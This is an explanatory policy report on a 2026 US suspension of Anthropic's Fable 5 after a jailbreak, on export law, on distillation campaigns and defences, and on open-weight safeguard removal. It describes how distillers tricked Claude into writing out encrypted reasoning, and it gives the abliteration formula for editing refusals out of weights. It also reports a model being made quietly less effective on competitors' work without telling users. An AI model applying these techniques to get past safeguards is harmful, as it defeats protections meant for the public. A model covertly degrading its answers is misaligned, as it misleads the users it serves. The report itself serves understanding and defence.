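Some of the government's case holds up even if Amazon's finding was minor. Anthropic had said publicly since April that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was such a model, and its safeguards kept ordinary users from its most dangerous abilities. If a tester gets around them within days, officials can't immediately know how much further the same approach would go. An attacker would keep anything obtained while officials investigated, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on. On this reasoning, a short pause is a sensible precaution even if the alarm turns out to be false.

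Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. Semafor reported that the government thought Anthropic had given it to partners with close links to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also mentioned reports that a Chinese group had gained access. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not address either problem.

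Anthropic's answer to the precautionary argument relies on setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a wide margin between what Fable 5 will do and what would be dangerous. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful task, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within this margin and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

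An administration official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models a threat because none surpassed the level of Mythos. But those models could do everything described in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak was a reason to single out Fable 5 only if it might lead to something worse. No public evidence shows that it did. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were stronger than the government feared on 12 June.

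The tests support Anthropic's view of the jailbreak, but they took place after the order, so officials didn't have the results when they decided. They could have waited a few days for them, or asked CAISI to check the jailbreak first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another source suggested that the solution might simply be a change of attitude at the company, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That would make the order partly a punishment for Anthropic's behavior, which has little to do with how dangerous its model was.

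Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to the company, arguing that it had described its product as a weapon so often that a government believed it.

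### Can using a model count as exporting it?

American export law covers technical information as well as physical goods. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the foreigner's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of the June 2026 letter unprecedented.

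Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern. But the regulation is about particular countries, and the department also used it to restrict users in Britain and Canada.

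It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities, and each would reach different people.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, since customers never receive the weights | It could lock out engineers who are needed to fix the safeguards |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain certain information | The letter named two models and didn't mention particular answers |
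| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department had long held that remote use of software isn't an export |

Only the last of these fits an order against all foreign users, and it conflicts with the department's earlier advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export-control bureau told companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

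At the time, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use of American technology. The House of Representatives had passed it in January. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

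The government could argue that distillation makes remote use similar to an export, since it lets a foreign company acquire some of a model's abilities through ordinary access. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The rule on deemed exports doesn't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation wouldn't turn a chatbot's reply into an export.

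The government describes the technical risk well, but the current regulations weren't written with distillation in mind. An order based on distillation would also make more sense if it targeted customers who send suspiciously many requests, since almost nobody who asks Fable 5 for help is trying to copy it.

Export lawyers disagreed about how a court would rule. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that an AI model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are for. Members of Congress also raised questions, writing in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers.

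Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 in its products. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. A week later the government withdrew the order. Legion then dropped the suit, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so the court never ruled on whether remote access is an export. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s also ended without a final answer because the government changed its rules first.

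### Did the order prevent any spread?

The order showed that a government can stop people from using a hosted model. Anthropic ended access worldwide in an evening, replaced a safeguard and brought the model back. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, it could not have cut off access to downloaded copies or replaced their safeguards.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The argument is persuasive for downloaded weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint because every request goes through servers that the developer controls or rents. That is why this order took effect so quickly.

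There is much less evidence that the order kept a dangerous capability from anyone. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers who lost Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its leading models. According to Axios, Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, so most of the people the order newly excluded were Americans and citizens of friendly countries.

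The order would have prevented more if someone had been close to a serious jailbreak, since 18 days offline and a stronger classifier might have stopped real attacks. Nobody has reported such a case, though a successful precaution often leaves no evidence of what it prevented.

The order had little effect on the ways the model itself might spread. Thieves could still try to steal the weights, and other developers kept building their own models. The order interrupted distillation only while it was in force, and a group collecting answers for this purpose could resume on 1 July. In the invented example from the first section, a well-funded group acquired a capability through distillation at a rate of 0.5 a year. At that rate, the chance of success in any particular 18 days is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 18/365), or about 2.4 percent.

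### What did customers and defenders lose?

Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had to change models overnight. Most could fall back on Opus 4.8 or a competitor, so the damage probably varied a lot. Legion's account of its losses comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic's losses may have gone beyond 18 days of sales. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and Kahn noted that the order could make investors doubt whether Anthropic could keep its best models on the market.

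Defenders lost the tool that Anthropic had released to help them. Baran reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate work. Approved American partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

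The order also used up part of the head start. If Mythos 5 had the same seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, its users lost about 7 percent of their time to prepare during the two weeks offline, while rivals lost none. The loss was probably smaller for open-source software, because maintainers already had a backlog of reported flaws and two weeks without new reports may not have delayed many repairs. The shutdown could have delayed more repairs at large companies that were able to fix flaws as fast as they found them.

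Some of the harm was diplomatic. Sobhan reported that European lawmakers described Washington's power over American models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own. If other countries build independent models, the United States will have less control over the spread of AI, because its orders won't apply to those models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. They would take their knowledge of training methods with them.

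### The price of a stricter filter

Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't published how often.

Even a small error rate can block many legitimate users, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99 percent of attacks but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 attacks and blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for every attack it stops. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

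Users reported a difference after Fable 5 returned. A columnist for Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, which is written for lawyers, had already seen the model refuse ordinary patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. After its return, the columnist found that it refused even more readily. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days that the model had got worse. These reports are weak evidence, because people who have just read about a new filter are more likely to notice refusals.

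When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A user whose request was wrongly blocked therefore still gets an answer from a good model. But this also makes the new classifier less useful as a barrier, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker may get much the same help from it. The classifier's main benefit would be stopping people who try to extend the technique to tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

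### What happened to later releases?

OpenAI was the first competitor affected. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners at the government's request. There were about 20 partners, according to Steptoe, and other organisations couldn't apply to join or see the list. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The executive order of 2 June had described cooperation as voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused a request. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

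Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, but the government and Anthropic would still have needed time to test the jailbreak before scoring it.

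Before the order, Amodei had said the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Anthropic repeated this in June and asked for a process set out in law. Rozenshtein also argues that Congress should set standards if the government is going to switch models on and off.

The administration instead continued with its voluntary framework and finished it in August. It still hadn't published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*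 (Tucker, 2026) reported that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even though many details are confidential. Secrecy may help if the details would show attackers what the testers look for, but it also prevents developers outside the talks from knowing what would trigger another order like the one in June.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from the review. The exemption would spare small developers a review that they may not be able to afford. But testing before release is especially important for open models, because nobody can recall them afterward.

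## How long before others have the same capability?

Even if nobody steals or publishes a model's weights, other developers can acquire its abilities through distillation or rediscovery. Many use both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### How one model learns from another's answers

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains a student model to predict every token in them. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

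L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and q is the probability the student gave that token, based on everything before it. A token with a 90 percent probability adds 0.1 to the sum, while one with a 1 percent probability adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different from the teacher.

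Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer skills with little loss of performance. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill somebody else's model.

People who train a student model on a teacher model's outputs mostly want reasoning traces, the working that the teacher writes out before it answers. A trace shows the student every step the teacher took to reach its answer. Anthropic compared full traces with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8 percent. The s1 dataset's roughly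 1,000 worked examples, which came from Google's Gemini, were enough to teach an ordinary model to reason step by step.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its factual knowledge. The models impressed human raters, but their weaknesses showed on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Training on reasoning traces seems to transfer more ability than training on answers alone, because a method for checking one's work is useful on many tasks.

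A distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This is probably in part because distillers collect useful answers and discard refusals, so the new model sees few examples of refusing. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions won't solve the problem, because a distiller can copy general reasoning ability from the answers to harmless ones.

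### The September 2026 warning

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House issued a memo about industrial-scale campaigns in April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

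In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, which helps protect American computer networks, issued a joint advisory about six Chinese AI firms. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). They also listed the models each firm had targeted and described how the firm disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

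Anthropic's threat report that month gave figures for five companies. The daily averages in the table are simple divisions and hide large peaks.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
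| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Some of this traffic came from people who thought they were using a different model. Anthropic reported that over ten days Moonshot had silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models, presented the answers as its Kimi model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests included working passwords and surveillance footage.

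China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In 2025, in response to earlier suspicions, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained their R1 model on reasoning examples from OpenAI. They accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained text written by other companies' models. Their response predates the 2026 campaigns and concerns an older model.

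Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory makes the basic claim more credible, since the agencies have their own sources. But neither the advisory nor the exchange counts show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model.

### Closing the reasoning leak

Claude's API gives customers its reasoning in encrypted form, so that they can send it back with the next message and the model can continue where it left off. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around the encryption by saving the encrypted reasoning, opening a new session and getting Claude to write it out in full. Another group asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort against its models that began in July. Those operators also got around the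 encryption without breaking it, by manipulating the model into repeating what it had protected.

Anthropic's main fix checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If a customer has changed any of them, the API returns an error or drops the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this check applies, on most of the affected models, only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, where the company sees the most abuse. On several newer models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it, so a distiller can't move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban.

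The company also added a classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and mistakenly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for many of the requests that Anthropic blocks. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI reported a similar improvement in its own tests. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

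These are large reductions, but the amount of data that still gets through is a better measure of the defences than the percentage blocked, because a distiller may not need much. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be 1.5 million, about 1,500 times as many examples as s1 contains. This comparison doesn't prove that the defences fail, since long programming tasks probably need far more examples than the mathematics problems in s1.

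A distiller can also make up for poor data with more training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real developer would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. After that step, simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for an attacker to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

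OpenAI's results seem to conflict with this. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security, students trained on exact traces still did better than students trained on summaries after light reinforcement learning. The small amount of reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement, since a well-funded company could do much more. If so, hiding the traces would make distillation more expensive without stopping it, and the added expense would hinder small groups most.

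Distillers can also turn to a less protected model. Anthropic watched Zhipu try to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, give up, and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because Zhipu judged their safeguards weaker. This shows that Fable's safeguards worked, but also that one company's safeguards can't stop distillers from targeting another company's models.

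The accounts are hard to eliminate because distillers aren't the only people paying for them. Lawfare describes "transfer stations", services that resell access to Claude inside China while hiding where the requests come from. Their customers include students, professors and programmers, who get discounts of as much as 70 to 90 percent off the official price. Some operators also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. Agents for the trade have recruited people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person.

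Restricting access to a small group does more to prevent distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use. A distiller would have to send its requests through one of those organisations, and millions of exchanges from a single hospital or bank would be easy to notice.

### The cost to other customers

Preserved thinking also affects honest developers. Many of them shorten or edit long conversations to save money, and they have had to change their software. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. Anthropic says it has also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. According to 许, Anthropic complains that companies have an incentive to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers.

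The American government has so far left most of this work to the companies. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not put the accused developers on the Entity List, a step that would require American firms to get a licence before supplying them. Congress was considering a bill to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, and a separate defence bill would extend a military ban to models distilled from them. Such bans would reduce the number of customers for a distilled model but would not stop anyone from making one.

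### How much did distillation contribute?

In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies say distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assesses the gains as more mixed, large for some abilities and small for others.

A company that runs thousands of fake accounts presumably finds the answers useful. But these companies also do original research. DeepSeek published the training method for R1 in January 2025, and developers around the world have built on it. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean and grade training data, which saved its engineers work without necessarily teaching its model anything new. Alibaba used Claude to design training environments and to help research model architecture. Hosted access can therefore speed up a rival's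 own research as well as distillation.

If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and the new defences hold, models that start training in 2027 should fall further behind the American leaders. If the gap stays the same, either the companies can make progress without the copied reasoning or they have found another way to get it. Any effect may take a while to appear, because the companies still have the transcripts they collected before October.

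### Falling training costs

A developer that never sees the leader's answers still benefits from algorithmic progress, meaning ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. This progress comes from both better training data and better designs. For example, Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each query.

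*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is based on how well models predict text and leaves out many improvements made after pre-training. The highest, by Aaron Scher, is based on how quickly followers match abilities a leader has already shown, so it probably includes some benefit from distillation. A later estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is a factor of about 6 a year.

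If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a fall by a factor of F takes

t = ln F / ln r years.

| Fall in computing power needed | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the middle rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in 2.6 years. If chips also got cheaper, so that a dollar bought 40 percent more computing power each year, the same fall would take 2.2 years. These figures cover only the computing for a successful training run. A newcomer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

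The 10,000-fold fall in the last row would make it harder to control AI through its chips. Barnett says a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. After that fall, one to ten chips could do the same work in the same time. A government can inspect a few hundred large data centres, but it can't watch every computer that small without far more intrusive surveillance.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

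Mozilla estimates that open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones after about four months on average. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found delays of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The methods differ, so part of the apparent narrowing may come from how the researchers measured the delay.

A four-month lag is surprisingly short if computing power is what holds the followers back. At a rate of 6 times a year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only 1.8 in four months, so a follower would need more than half as much as the leader. Most Chinese developers probably have much less than that. They may be benefiting from distillation or from methods that make catching up unusually fast. Their benchmark scores may also overstate their ability, because a developer can train for a well-known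 test and do worse on unfamiliar work.

Individual abilities also differ from the average. Epoch AI estimates that the trend for the best models would reach Mythos Preview's hacking ability around November 2026. Adding Mozilla's four months gives about March 2027 for open-weight models, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With Epoch AI's margin of error, the open-weight date could fall between November 2026 and September 2027.

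There is no clear public evidence that an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests after the June order, but so did several models clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 deserves more attention because, shortly before its release, Zhipu ran a distillation campaign aimed at the hacking abilities of leading American models.

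### Would secrecy about methods lengthen the gap?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that worked through problems step by step before answering. The company hid the full reasoning and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later, and in January 2025, about four months after the o1 preview, it published R1 with its weights and method. DeepSeek might have been working on the idea already, and o1's release showed everyone else that the approach was worth pursuing.

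Other companies have also become less open. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some strategically important papers for six months before publication. A delay like that can be useful when followers are about four months behind, but only if people who know the method don't pass it on.

Researchers change jobs often, and California, where many of the leading companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If 30 people know a method and each has a one in ten chance of moving to a rival in a given year, the chance that at least one moves is 96 percent. With five people it is 41 percent. Even a researcher who takes no documents saves a new employer months of experiments by knowing which of a dozen ideas worked.

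Even if no employees leave, an organization may not keep a discovery to itself for long, because others can make it independently. GCHQ had public-key encryption to itself for only about four years, even though few outsiders were working on the problem. Many well-funded teams are now looking for better ways to train AI, and they read the same earlier papers and run into the same difficulties.

Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. The restrictions would ideally cover only work that increases general capabilities. Officials could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which makes this more practical. But researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a government might not let foreign inspectors into its own secret programme. AI that can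 do the research itself would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective.

A developer can at least stop its own models from helping competitors catch up. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would make the model less effective at some work on competing models without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). A visible refusal would have shown rivals what to work around. But a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model had been limited, which could also mislead people doing legitimate research.

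Secrecy about a method probably delays others by months when the method is new and few people know it. It also prevents university researchers, including some who study how to make AI safer, from checking the work.

### What is a head start worth?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 for preparing during the months before others catch up, because the cost of reaching a capability falls quickly. The first developer spends an enormous amount, and others can later do it for much less. Keeping the capability scarce forever would mean controlling more people and smaller computers every year. On this view, a restriction is worthwhile if enough protection is in place by the time it fails.

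The value of a restriction therefore depends on how fast defenders work. The eleven months estimated above may be enough for Project Glasswing's large partners, but they cover less than a quarter of the time open-source maintainers would need to clear their backlog. Paying more people to check and repair flaws could help maintainers more than another month of restriction.

Critics reply that for some harms, no adequate defence will be ready in time. Conditions for developing a Covid-19 vaccine were favourable, because scientists had already studied related viruses for years and governments spent heavily. Even so, the first fully tested vaccine was authorised almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and many countries waited much longer for enough doses. When an AI model first becomes able to help design a pathogen, nobody knows which pathogen to prepare for. Defenders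 would have to rely on general measures, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective masks, which take years to put in place across a country.

Barnett recommends not training catastrophically dangerous models at all. Once such a model exists, chip controls are much less effective, and its owner can't prove to other governments that every copy is gone. Barnett accepts that nobody may recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare early for a possible halt.

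Toner's objection to permanent control also applies here. Limits on training have to get stricter as algorithms improve, unless governments also slow research on algorithms, and either approach requires rivals to cooperate. Barnett's plan makes most sense for a harm that a few people could cause and that no realistic defence could reduce. It is much harder to justify for software flaws, because defenders can repair them and the same models help defenders find them.

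Governments can prepare for a capability before it appears. If a defence takes three years to build and the head start lasts eleven months, the work has to begin about two years before any model has the dangerous ability. Officials would have to pay for it based on a forecast, and critics could fairly say that nobody had yet demonstrated the danger.

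## What can be done once the weights are public?

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, on 3 March, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. In BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

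Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub even removed a short program that contained none of the weights and only downloaded them from elsewhere. The requests made LLaMA harder to find, but programmers were already building on it. Georgi Gerganov got the smallest version running on a laptop a week after the leak, and a few days later a Stanford team described how to fine-tune that version into a chatbot for less than $600. In July Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial use. Nobody has publicly linked a serious attack to LLaMA, but it was far weaker than the models people can download today.

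### Why a finished model is so hard to stop

Barnett opposes training catastrophically dangerous models because governments would have few good options afterwards. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and nobody can verify that its owner has deleted every copy. If the weights become public, it may be impossible to stop people from running them.

Running a released model costs far less than training one. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and one of Nvidia's B300 chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six chips can hold them. A standard server has eight. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that server costs about $17,000 a month, while 10,000 chips for a three-month training run cost about $65 million. A criminal gang could afford to rent the server but probably couldn't afford the training run.

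Running thousands of copies of a model at once still requires a data centre, so controls on chips can limit how heavily people use a public model even if they can't stop its use. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research. That work would probably need many copies and a lot of computing power for experiments, which makes it easier to restrict than using a model to hack one hospital.

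On deletion, Barnett points out that ordinary training already puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many earlier versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every authorised copy, somebody might recover the weights by measuring signals that leak from the hardware, which would be easiest for the developer. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare how much uranium its plant had made with how much was left, but copying a file leaves no such shortfall.

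The difficulty of confirming that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted is a much bigger problem for an arms-control treaty than for a takedown policy. Rival governments would need very strong proof before trusting each other to delete the model. People running a website don't need to know where every copy is if they are only trying to keep it from casual users.

Barnett thinks the authorities might stop further spread if only a limited group has the weights, but could hardly verify that they had. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of posting the file in a given month. With ten holders, the chance that it becomes public that month is about 10 percent, so investigators have some time to find them all. With 1,000 holders, publication is almost certain. Meta had also given LLaMA to a limited group, and one person posted it.

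### How quickly do the safeguards come off?

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu considered the model capable enough to warrant holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence.

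By 31 August, a startup called Abliteration was selling access to a version of Zhipu's model with the refusals removed. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported that the company markets it for offensive hacking and security testing, though it still blocks some material, such as sexual content involving children. Zhipu's safeguards lasted a few days at most after the public release.

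The startup takes its name from abliteration, a way of removing refusals by editing the weights directly. It builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. Arditi's team found that requests a model refuses are shifted in one consistent direction from requests it answers. To find that direction, they took the average point for harmful requests, m₁, and for harmless ones, m₀:

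r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖.

They then changed every block of weights W that adds to the model's running state:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W.

The second term is the part of W's output that points along r. Removing it stops the model from producing the signal that leads it to refuse, but leaves most of its other abilities intact. The method requires some sample requests and a little arithmetic, but no retraining.

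A report published on 20 November by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the estimate as $4,400 and says the share of requests the model refused fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

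A capable hacking tool remains. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If so, an open-weight model caught up on this skill in about five months, less than half the eleven months the average trends suggested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used a wider set of tests and put two slightly older open models four to seven months behind the closed ones.

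Anthropic's tests found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. Someone running a private copy can keep trying, because no developer can close their account. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one working exploit. They aren't fully independent, since the model will fail on some flaws every time, but a low success rate per attempt still protects people less than it seems to.

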